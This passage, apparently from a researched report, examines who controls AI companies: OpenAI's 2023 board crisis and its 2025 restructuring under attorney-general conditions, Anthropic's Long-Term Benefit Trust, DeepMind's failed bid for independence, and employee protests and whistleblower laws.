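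On Sunday the board replaced Murati, its interim chief executive, because she wanted Altman back and had tried to rehire him. Her successor was Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. The directors also issued a statement standing by their decision to fire Altman, and Murati told Nadella that she would not sign it. Late that evening Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there, according to Fortune (2023).

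Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. At about 2:30 a.m. Altman asked how her meeting with the directors was going, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad." When he asked whether it was time to send them a letter from the staff, she told him it wouldn't matter. She wrote that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep him away from AGI.

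The letter went out on Monday with Murati's name first. The signers demanded that the whole board resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman. Otherwise, they said, they might leave for Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Sutskever signed too and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Murati texted Microsoft's technology chief, "Ilya signed our petition," and added that the board seemed close to resigning.

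The directors kept their majority after Sutskever's defection because three of the four who remained still agreed. But he was the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI, and he had written the case for the dismissal. The two sides negotiated on Tuesday, November 21, and announced late that night, Pacific time, that Altman would return.

### What each side gave up

The new board had three members. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. D'Angelo kept his seat.

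| | What they got | What they gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and Brockman | Their jobs, and the departure of three directors who had voted to dismiss Altman | Their seats on the board. Altman also accepted an investigation. |
| The directors who dismissed him | A seat for D'Angelo, and the investigation | The dismissal itself, and the seats of Toner, McCauley and Sutskever |
| Microsoft | A working OpenAI under Altman and, soon afterward, an observer on the board without a vote | The research team it had offered Altman |
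| The staff | Altman's return | Nothing, though they gained no seat or vote either |

Accounts differ on how independent the new directors were. McCauley testified that Altman had proposed Taylor for the board months earlier, and that she doubted Taylor could be impartial about Altman. As she recalled, Taylor had mentioned his long connection with Altman when D'Angelo interviewed him. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

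Microsoft's part is also disputed. According to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026), Nadella acknowledged messages in which he rejected some proposed directors and approved others, but he described the messages as suggestions. Lopatto (2026), also reporting live for The Verge, noted that Microsoft put forward 14 names and that only one, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined the board, some months later. Microsoft evidently could not choose the directors, but it may have been able to block them, since Altman and Nadella had told D'Angelo that weekend that one arrangement he proposed would not work.

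Taylor pointed out that the outgoing board formally appointed the new one. Franco's Cortes also voted for its own replacement, and neither vote shows how free the choice was.

The old board included people who worked on AI policy and safety. Nadella said he had suggested "mostly general business leaders" because he "didn't think the challenge was safety." Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience in the subject.

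### The investigation

Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation and hired the law firm WilmerHale, as OpenAI (2023) announced. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings but not the report.

The firm concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024), the firm found that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances did not cause the decision, and that Altman had done nothing that required the board to dismiss him. This does not mean that the board was wrong to do so. The summary accepted that the directors had acted within their discretion, and Taylor told reporters that they had acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI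 board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). But according to Gerut's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board as law firm's review rips* (2024), they had not realized that dismissing Altman would destabilize the company, and they had given him no chance to respond.

The finding about safety seems to conflict with McCauley's list, but the two are compatible if the directors had no particular objection to OpenAI's products and believed that Altman was misleading them about how the company checked those products. A board in that position cannot tell whether the products are safe. Schizer similarly testified at the trial that a board could not accept a false statement about a safety review even if the model turned out to be harmless. Taylor's description of the affair as "simply a breakdown in trust" leaves out what the directors could no longer trust Altman about.

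Altman rejoined the board on the day the summary of the investigation appeared, less than four months after he agreed to stay off it. The investigation was a concession, because the new directors decided who would conduct it and how much the public would learn. Toner and McCauley had left the board before the investigation began, so they could not insist on publication.

### Why almost everyone signed

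About 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed the letter when it became public on Monday morning. The count soon rose to 738 and then 747, or 97 percent of the staff. Field puts the final number above 750.

The signing looks like one of Granovetter's cascades, in which each person joins once enough others have. But going first lacked the usual danger, because the first dozen names belonged to executives and senior researchers, and a junior engineer who signed early was agreeing with her bosses. By the time 700 colleagues had signed, refusing was probably the riskier choice. Someone who signed after that might have been devoted to Altman or might only have wanted to avoid being conspicuous, so the total doesn't show how many signers supported him.

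Many employees were loyal to Altman. He estimated that he had always spent about a quarter of his time on recruiting, so he had probably helped to hire many of the signers. The best evidence of loyalty is that Pachocki and others resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anybody a job, but only a handful of people did so.

The other employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI was about to let employees sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt. While Microsoft was discussing whether to hire the staff, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, estimated that paying them for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included. The lower figure averages about $32 million for each of 770 people, though early employees held far more than recent ones.

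The share sale is a better explanation for why employees signed the letter than for why they would have left. Leaving might have destroyed the value of their own shares. Microsoft's offer reduced that risk by giving them jobs under the same leader, with the same colleagues, and possibly some compensation for their losses. Signing also did not commit employees to leaving, because they said only that they might resign.

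The evidence for peer pressure is mostly anecdotal. Some employees told reporters that longtime colleagues had called them late on Sunday and urged them to sign. Toner said in a 2024 podcast that people had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman and had heard only two options, his immediate return or the end of the company. She had an obvious interest in this explanation, but the speed of the signing fits it.

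The directors strengthened all of these pressures by saying so little. Nadella "couldn't get clear answers", as Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* paraphrases his testimony, and he suspected jealousy. Murati pressed the board for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), even though she had supplied much of the evidence. Toner thought Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realize "that she was the wind". Toner also objected that Murati never told her team how much her own complaints had contributed to the decision.

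The letter may not have been a vote of confidence in Altman. Murati and Sutskever both signed it within weeks of accusing him of deceiving his colleagues. At the trial, Murati stood by her criticisms but said that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever gave the same reason for changing his mind and called his vote to reinstate Altman "a Hail Mary", as Piedmont Exedra reported. He held about $4 billion in shares but testified that losing them had not worried him. If two people who had argued for Altman's dismissal could sign to save the company, others with milder doubts could have done so too. Kuran's preference falsification may also have worked against the board. The directors knew what senior staff said about Altman in private and seem to have overestimated how many would repeat it in public.

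### Was this a softliner revolt?

The directors in some ways resembled softliners, who want the ruling group to open up to outsiders. Three of them did not work at OpenAI, their legal duty was to a charitable mission, and they wanted safety experts on the board. Murati's text about keeping Altman's hands off AGI suggests they worried about how much power he would have.

But none of the evidence from the trial shows them asking for outsiders to share in decisions, for example by having an independent panel approve new models or regulators inspect them, or for the public to be told more about the models. They wanted a different chief executive. Shear wrote on the Monday that the board had not removed Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety", and that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models, as Fortune (2023) reported. If the merger with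 Anthropic had gone ahead, the leaders of another private company would have taken control.

The testimony about motives mostly supports a more ordinary explanation, that the directors had stopped believing what Altman told them. Sutskever's memo, McCauley's list and WilmerHale's summary all support this. Murati described her own criticism as "completely management related". Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, told colleagues in an email that Sunday that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" over various issues (Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *The fate of civilization is at stake*). Scott was allied with Altman and may have preferred to see a personal quarrel, but Sutskever's memo does describe several disputes about who would run what.

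However, a dispute over honesty can also be a dispute over power. OpenAI's rules already provided for something close to power-sharing. Half of its directors did not work for Altman, and they could legally dismiss him with one more vote. If he could mislead them about safety reviews, remove the ones who asked questions and fill the empty seats with people he preferred, this check would exist only in the company's documents. The directors were defending an existing limit on the chief executive, whereas a softliner tries to create a new one. Their defense failed, and the public would have gained no direct say even if it had succeeded.

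Staff used their leverage to restore Altman, and within two days of the letter they had most of what they demanded. They did not ask for a vote on the next board, a right to see the investigation or a say in when the company released its models, and they got none of these. The directors and Altman would both have found it hard to refuse such a demand from 747 people, because each side needed the staff more than it needed the other. The letter was therefore a missed opportunity for anyone who wanted shared control, though nothing suggests that many of the signers wanted it.

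### Could the board have held out?

The directors who wanted to keep Altman out still had a legal majority on Tuesday, and nobody could have made them resign. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" because it "significantly increased the credibility" of the threat to leave and gave Altman more leverage.

The offer changed both how likely the staff were to leave and what would happen if they did. Suppose, for illustration, that the directors valued an intact OpenAI under a new chief executive at 10, and OpenAI under Altman with a new board at 4. Before the offer, employees who left would have scattered among several companies, an outcome the directors might have valued at 3 because Altman would at least have had to start again. If *p* is the chance that the staff would stay, holding out was worth 10*p* + 3(1 − *p*), which is more than 4 whenever *p* is above about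 14 percent.

After the offer, the staff could leave together and rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft, with Altman in charge and no nonprofit board above him. If the directors valued that outcome at 0, holding out made sense only if *p* was above 40 percent, but they had just received a letter signed by nearly all the staff. Even a director willing to see OpenAI destroyed had a reason to settle, because destroying it would no longer have stopped Altman.

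The directors would have kept little of value if they had held out and the staff had left. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and already had a license to its technology. Nadella said publicly during the crisis that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them"; he later said he meant to reassure customers that the products would survive. The nonprofit could have kept its name and its legal rights to the models, but it would have needed new staff to develop them and somebody else's chips to run them on.

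The employees' threat to leave for Microsoft might have been a bluff. Moving 747 people there would have taken time, and some of them did not want to work there. Lightcap's estimate suggests that compensating them properly would have cost Microsoft about twice what it had invested in OpenAI. If the directors had waited a few weeks, some employees might have gone back to work under Shear, while others joined Google or Musk's company. Nadella and Murati both worried about losing people to competitors. But the directors could not know how many would stay, and they would have lost the company if they were wrong.

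The directors had a better chance of winning before they acted. Nadella called the episode "amateur city" and complained that nobody had consulted OpenAI's largest investor. Sutskever later thought the board had rushed because it was inexperienced. He had not expected employees to feel strongly about the news either way. By questioning the people named in the memo, the directors could have gathered evidence that did not depend on Murati. If they had also secured her agreement to defend the decision, employees would have heard the case for it from an executive they knew. According to Toner, the board was relying on Murati to make the decision look legitimate, but she wanted the board to do that before she would serve as interim chief executive.

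But each of these steps would have warned Altman. Sutskever feared this, and the attempts to remove D'Angelo and Toner suggest that he had reason to. Secrecy got the directors their four votes, but it also meant they began Friday with no allies among the staff, executives or investors. In a 2024 podcast that Musk's lawyer played to the jury, Altman said that the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*).

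The directors could have explained the dismissal publicly on Friday without warning anyone in advance. They could have said that Altman had misled them about safety reviews and described one or two documented cases. This would have exposed Murati as a source and risked a lawsuit from Altman, although by early Monday he was worried that the directors were preparing "crazy lawsuits" against him. But it would have given employees something to weigh against their fear that the company would collapse, and made it harder for executives who knew the evidence to call the dismissal inexplicable. It is doubtful that this would have been enough, because the share sale and Microsoft's offer would still have given employees reasons to back Altman.

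## Have boards, trusts and courts made AI company leaders share control since 2023?

OpenAI's nonprofit board still had legal control of the company after its attempt to dismiss Altman failed. Investors reportedly disliked this arrangement, and in December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end it. Under the plan, the business would be run by a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would hire its own staff and fund charitable work in health care, education and science. It would have had no more say over OpenAI's models than any other minority shareholder.

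### How the plan failed

Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the people a charity exists to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Attorney General Kathy Jennings began a review in October 2024 in response to early news of OpenAI's recapitalization plan. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and coordinated with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI had its headquarters and charitable assets.

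Opponents of the plan went public in April 2025. A group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta. Twelve former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo and Campbell, filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit against the company, arguing that nonprofit control was essential to the mission and that OpenAI's leaders had used it to recruit staff. Then Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) urged both attorneys general to oppose the plan. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted more than 30 signers, nine of them former employees. The signers pointed out that OpenAI's legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, which is different from building AGI, and argued that the plan would transfer control of AGI from a charity to a profit-making business.

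On May 5 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Jennings's office said that she and Bonta had prompted the change, and OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, acknowledged changing the plan in discussions with the two states, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

It is harder to tell how much the former employees contributed. The reversal came 18 days after their letter, but Jennings had begun her review six months before the letter. OpenAI didn't credit its critics. Ten days after the reversal, it told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the April petition "advances serious misconceptions". The former employees could no longer put pressure on OpenAI by refusing to work. They needed somebody else who could stop the plan, and Jennings and Bonta could at least have gone to court.

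### What the attorneys general obtained

Negotiations continued until late October 2025, when Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object to a revised restructuring and OpenAI accepted 20 conditions. The table draws on a comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| | Structure from 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
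| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full control of management | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints the directors and can halt releases on safety grounds |
| Whether the mission outranks profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Oversight by the attorneys general | Broad, because the nonprofit ran everything | Almost none | Covers the nonprofit's remaining powers and the 20 conditions |
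| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to the nonprofit's safety powers |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above a cap | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company's value rises tenfold within 15 years |

The result was much better for the nonprofit than the first plan, but left it with less control than it had before. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize the letters, wrote with his co-authors that it was both a "substantial improvement" and "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's mission.

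The attorneys general gained mostly procedural rights for themselves. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), senior company executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission, a sale of control or a reduction in its own rights. Bonta can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. This arrangement belongs on the third step of the scale, because a state gets advance notice and can sue, but OpenAI's boards still decide.

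The agreement resembles a pact because OpenAI accepted limits that a court can enforce, and the attorneys general dropped their objection to the restructuring. It also shows that relying on outsiders to bargain for the public is risky, because they have interests of their own. California's first condition, for example, is that OpenAI keep its headquarters in the state.

Both attorneys general are elected, and their successors may care less about AI. The attorneys general also had the most leverage before the restructuring closed, when OpenAI needed their consent to avoid a fight. To enforce the conditions now, they would have to notice a violation and bring a case.

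### Who can stop a model at OpenAI

The conditions gave or preserved three main kinds of decision rights:

- **Appointments.** The nonprofit's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.
- **Changes to the structure.** The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or most of its assets, or issue new shares that can vote on directors.
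- **Safety.** The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can require changes or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. On these questions the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.

The third right matters most for sharing power, because it is an enforceable veto over the decision that safety staff and chief executives most often fight about. Whether it actually shares power depends on who holds it. The nonprofit's board chooses the committee's members and fills its own vacancies, so outsiders have no vote on who joins either body.

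In October 2025, all but one of the nonprofit's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so most of the people with the power to dismiss the company's directors were company directors themselves. The exception was Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but can't be a company director. The conditions gave the nonprofit a year to have a second director who wasn't on the company's board, which would still leave most of its directors on both boards.

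The committee is more independent of Altman than the full board is. After he left it in September 2024, its members were Kolter, D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. D'Angelo had voted to dismiss Altman the year before. But the members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees, and Not For Private Gain argued that they need full-time staff and outside experts to do more than approve what executives propose. The nonprofit also has a financial reason to favor speed, because it has a right to extra shares.

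People outside OpenAI can't easily tell whether the committee has used its veto. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. California's agreement requires the company to report publicly each year on progress toward its mission, but doesn't require the committee to publish its decisions. Employees can at least appeal to the committee, as dismissed researchers did when they wrote to it in 2026.

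The veto falls between a procedural right and power-sharing. It would clearly count as power-sharing if people outside the company's board held most of the committee's seats and chose their own successors.

### Why Musk's lawsuit changed nothing

Musk wanted the court to undo the restructuring and remove Altman. In May 2026 an advisory jury, whose verdict does not bind the judge, found that he had brought his claims too late. The judge agreed and dismissed them, so the court never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose.

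The lawsuit had no effect on who controls OpenAI, which puts it on the lowest step of the scale. But it may have added to the pressure on the company in the spring of 2025, when it was one of several threats to the original plan.

Musk was a worse advocate for the public than an attorney general. He was suing over promises that went back to 2015, so his claims could be filed too late, whereas Attorneys General Jennings and Bonta reviewed OpenAI's new structure before it took effect. His own AI company would also have gained if the court had disrupted OpenAI, while Jennings had a legal duty to represent the charity's beneficiaries.

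### What Anthropic's trust controls

Anthropic's founders set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust without being required to by an attorney general. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove a majority of the directors.

Anthropic's trust elects three of the company's seven directors outright, and the founders' special share gives them a majority of the vote for three more. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reported that the trust nominates the seventh but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. The founders expect to control that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts companies in which one holder has most of the votes.

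Suppose the trust's three directors want to delay a model and the founders' three want to release it. The seventh director, whom both sides had to agree on, decides. If they can't agree on anyone, the seat stays empty and the board splits three to three. If the chief executive can still break ties, as he could before the listing, a deadlock would favor the founders over the trust, which gives the founders a reason to reject a nominee they dislike.

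The trust's majority on the board has already proved fragile. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had given trust-appointed directors a majority. Jay Kreps, another trust-appointed director, resigned in May, and loops pointed out that the trust had not replaced him by early October. Nothing in the public documents suggests that the founders caused the delay.

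The trustees, who have no seat on Anthropic's board and no stake in its profits, are more independent than most of OpenAI's nonprofit directors. According to Zinner, they choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the nominating committee, and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Lichtenberg listed the four in office in October:

- Neil Shah, the chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative
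- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

None of them made a career in AI safety, which helps explain why Mowshowitz called the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

The trustees also have less direct power than OpenAI's safety committee, since they can't halt a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) noted that the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that trustees who disagreed with the directors would have to go to the trouble of removing them, and might not be able to remove a majority. Even directors the trust chose must balance the public benefit against shareholders' financial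 interests, whereas OpenAI's directors must put the mission first on safety questions.

| | OpenAI's safety committee | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Can it halt a model? | Yes | No, only through directors |
| Can it choose the company's directors? | No, but the nonprofit's full board can | Three of the seven, and a fourth with consent |
| Who chooses its members? | The nonprofit's board, most of whose directors also sat on the company's board in October 2025 | The existing trustees |
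| What must the company's directors weigh on safety questions? | The mission alone | The public benefit, the people affected and shareholders' returns |

It is unclear how easily others could change or abolish the trust. Before the listing, the company's charter allowed the trust's special share to be converted into an ordinary one only if the trust and large majorities of several shareholder classes agreed. But loops assumed that the trust agreement, which was not public, gave a large majority of shareholders some way to dissolve the trust. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic's staff and founders can together overrule the trust. If so, its independence may also depend on the staff.

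The trustees' right to choose three directors is a small but real case of power-sharing, because they choose their own successors and the charter gives their vote legal force. The right does not extend to the release of models. The founders gave up this power voluntarily, not because of a split, and kept enough voting power to outvote everyone else on most other matters.

### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

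Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in 2014 and agreed to create an ethics board to oversee its technology. Google never disclosed the board's members. DeepMind's leaders thought no single corporation should control the powerful AI they hoped to build, so they spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, at one point proposing a form that nonprofits use. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its own AI research group, Google Brain.

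These insiders ran DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, and were far more senior than the nine former employees who wrote to the attorneys general about OpenAI. Google would have lost a great deal if they had resigned. But Google owned DeepMind, covered its losses and supplied its computing power. DeepMind was not a charity, so no attorney general had a duty to protect its mission. Google conceded an ethics board, but the bid for independence had no effect.

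### Does an outside authority make the difference?

OpenAI's former employees got much of what they wanted, while DeepMind's leaders got almost nothing despite having more leverage of their own. This supports the view that insiders succeed when an outside authority with legal power takes up their case. An attorney general can act without fearing dismissal, owning shares or persuading 700 colleagues to sign a letter, and can keep pressing the company after the people who complained have moved on to other jobs.

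But Jennings started before the former employees wrote to her, and might have demanded similar conditions without them. They may have helped by explaining which powers were worth saving, since they knew how OpenAI worked and what its leaders had promised. Leaders can also share power without a legal threat, as Anthropic's founders did when they gave the trust some power. Outside authority seems most useful for stopping leaders from taking back power that they or their predecessors gave away. OpenAI's founders chose in 2015 to make it a charity, and Jennings and Bonta could hold their successors to part of that choice. They could not have done this with a company that had always been an ordinary business, as most AI companies have.

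Critics argue that even OpenAI's leaders made mostly formal concessions. Some told CalMatters that the agreement was full of holes (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025). Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The nonprofit's board arguably tried to in 2023, when it dismissed a chief executive it no longer trusted, but its defeat supports Weissman's conclusion. The safety committee would face the same problem if it halted a model that the staff and investors badly wanted to release. They could again threaten to leave, and the directors would again have to decide whether their legal power was worth using.

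The critics' case is weaker on the changes that OpenAI had to abandon. Its leaders spent months on a plan to end the nonprofit's control completely, which they had little reason to do if that control did not constrain them. A veto can also influence executives without being used, if they run an extra month of tests because they expect the committee to ask for them. The committee's secrecy makes this impossible to confirm.

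Some of the powers that the nonprofit kept may suit OpenAI's leaders. Not For Private Gain cited a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover bid by Musk. The nonprofit also has the sole right to appoint the company's directors, which protects management from shareholders such as Microsoft if most of the nonprofit's own directors are loyal to management. The same right would limit management if the nonprofit's board were independent, so the choice of the nonprofit's next few directors may matter more than any of the 20 conditions.

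## When have employees changed what their own AI company does?

In 2018, Google's employees persuaded it to give up a military AI contract. In 2026, they wrote a letter to try to stop a much larger one, but Google signed it the day the press reported the letter. Between those protests, former OpenAI employees won the freedom to criticize the company, and California passed a law protecting some AI workers who report dangers. The employees who succeeded usually asked for something their leaders could grant with little loss, although some requests of this kind also failed.

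### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. In spring 2018, Google employees wrote to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the company's part in it and to promise that Google would never build technology for war. Intelligibberish's *Google Hands the Pentagon Its Entire AI Stack for Classified Work* (2026) reports that roughly 4,000 employees signed the letter and a dozen resigned.

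Most of the signers did not work on Maven, so they could not withhold work from it. But nine engineers refused to build a security feature that Google needed for classified contracts, and every large technology company was then trying to hire its rivals' AI researchers. The Maven contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, while Google's annual revenue was more than $100 billion.

In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. That autumn it dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because of the principles. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors.

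Employees had won most of what they asked for, but Google's leaders wrote the principles and could change them. In February 2025 they removed the ban on weapons and surveillance, which had lasted less than seven years. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the post that announced the change and cited global competition for leadership in AI.

The protest affected Google's reputation for longer than it affected its policy. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) quotes a March 2026 New York Times report that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven and might back out again.

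### Leaving OpenAI, and being able to talk about it

OpenAI's superalignment team studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. In 2023 the company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and spread its work among other groups. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, estimated that summer that about half of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety had left. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, left in October, and OpenAI disbanded his team too.

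There is no public sign that these departures changed how OpenAI built or released its models, but one of them exposed a rule that the company soon abandoned. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, promising never to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his equity made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

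The news site Vox reported the practice in mid-May. Altman said that he was embarrassed by it and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within about a week, the company was writing to former employees to release them from the agreements.

Kokotajlo had already left OpenAI, so he had no work to withhold, but he could still refuse to sign. His demand was also in the interest of his former colleagues, since most of them owned equity and would leave someday. Once the rule was public, OpenAI had little reason to fight for it, because giving it up did not affect any decision about its products.

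The change seems to have lasted. A year later, Kokotajlo and 11 other former employees openly opposed OpenAI's restructuring in court. The written releases also gave the former employees who received them a procedural right. A release is harder to take back than a policy because the former employee can show it to a judge.

### The right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Only five still worked for either company, and the four at OpenAI signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to make four promises:

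- They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away money that people had already earned.
- They would give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
- They would let current and former staff discuss risks in public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
- They would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

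The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signers was legal. OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous hotline, and it later published its policy on raising concerns. But the big developers did not accept all of the promises. The fourth was probably the hardest to accept, since it would let an employee decide when the other channels had failed.

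The signers had little leverage of their own, because eight had already left and four of the other five could not make a threat under their own names. But they could offer legislators a ready-made list, and California wrote part of it into law the following year.

### What the law protects

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The table compares the California law with a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and with the British law that covers DeepMind's London staff.

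| | Who is covered | What they may disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's act | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate |
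| Federal bill, introduced in May 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI, a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger, or security lapses that could let someone steal the technology | Regulators, the US attorney general, Congress, or a manager |
| British law | Workers, including after they leave | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health and safety, and cover-ups, if disclosure is in the public interest | The employer or a regulator, and the press under stricter conditions |

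California's act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the act lists, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Companies can't use a contract to block a protected report, and employees can sue over retaliation. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and brief their directors every quarter.

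The act gives safety staff some of what the 13 signers wanted, but most engineers at an AI company do not have the job it describes. An engineer without that job who discovers a hidden danger would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. The act also does not protect anyone who goes to a journalist. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would probably not help an employee who objects to a lawful military use of AI.

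The federal bill would fill some of these gaps. An employee could report a serious danger to Congress even if nobody had broken a law, and a company could not make her sign away that right. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill with sponsors from both parties, and it went to the Senate's health and labor committee. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

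### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic was refusing. Employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to refuse too. They did not want the Pentagon to use the models for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight" (quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*).

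The organizers faced the same problem as Przeworski's nine generals. They wrote that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Their open letter had more than 200 signers on Thursday, February 26 (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*). By Saturday, 573 people from Google and 93 from OpenAI had signed (*Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns*, 2026). TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later put the total at almost a thousand.

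OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon the day after the letter appeared. Under the main terms, published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon may use the company's AI "for all lawful purposes". The ban on the AI directing autonomous weapons on its own applies only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI also kept control of its safety filters and agreed to supply its models only through the cloud, so that nobody could install them in a drone.

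Three days after the deal, OpenAI announced extra wording that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the government buys from brokers. The company also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. Altman admitted the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

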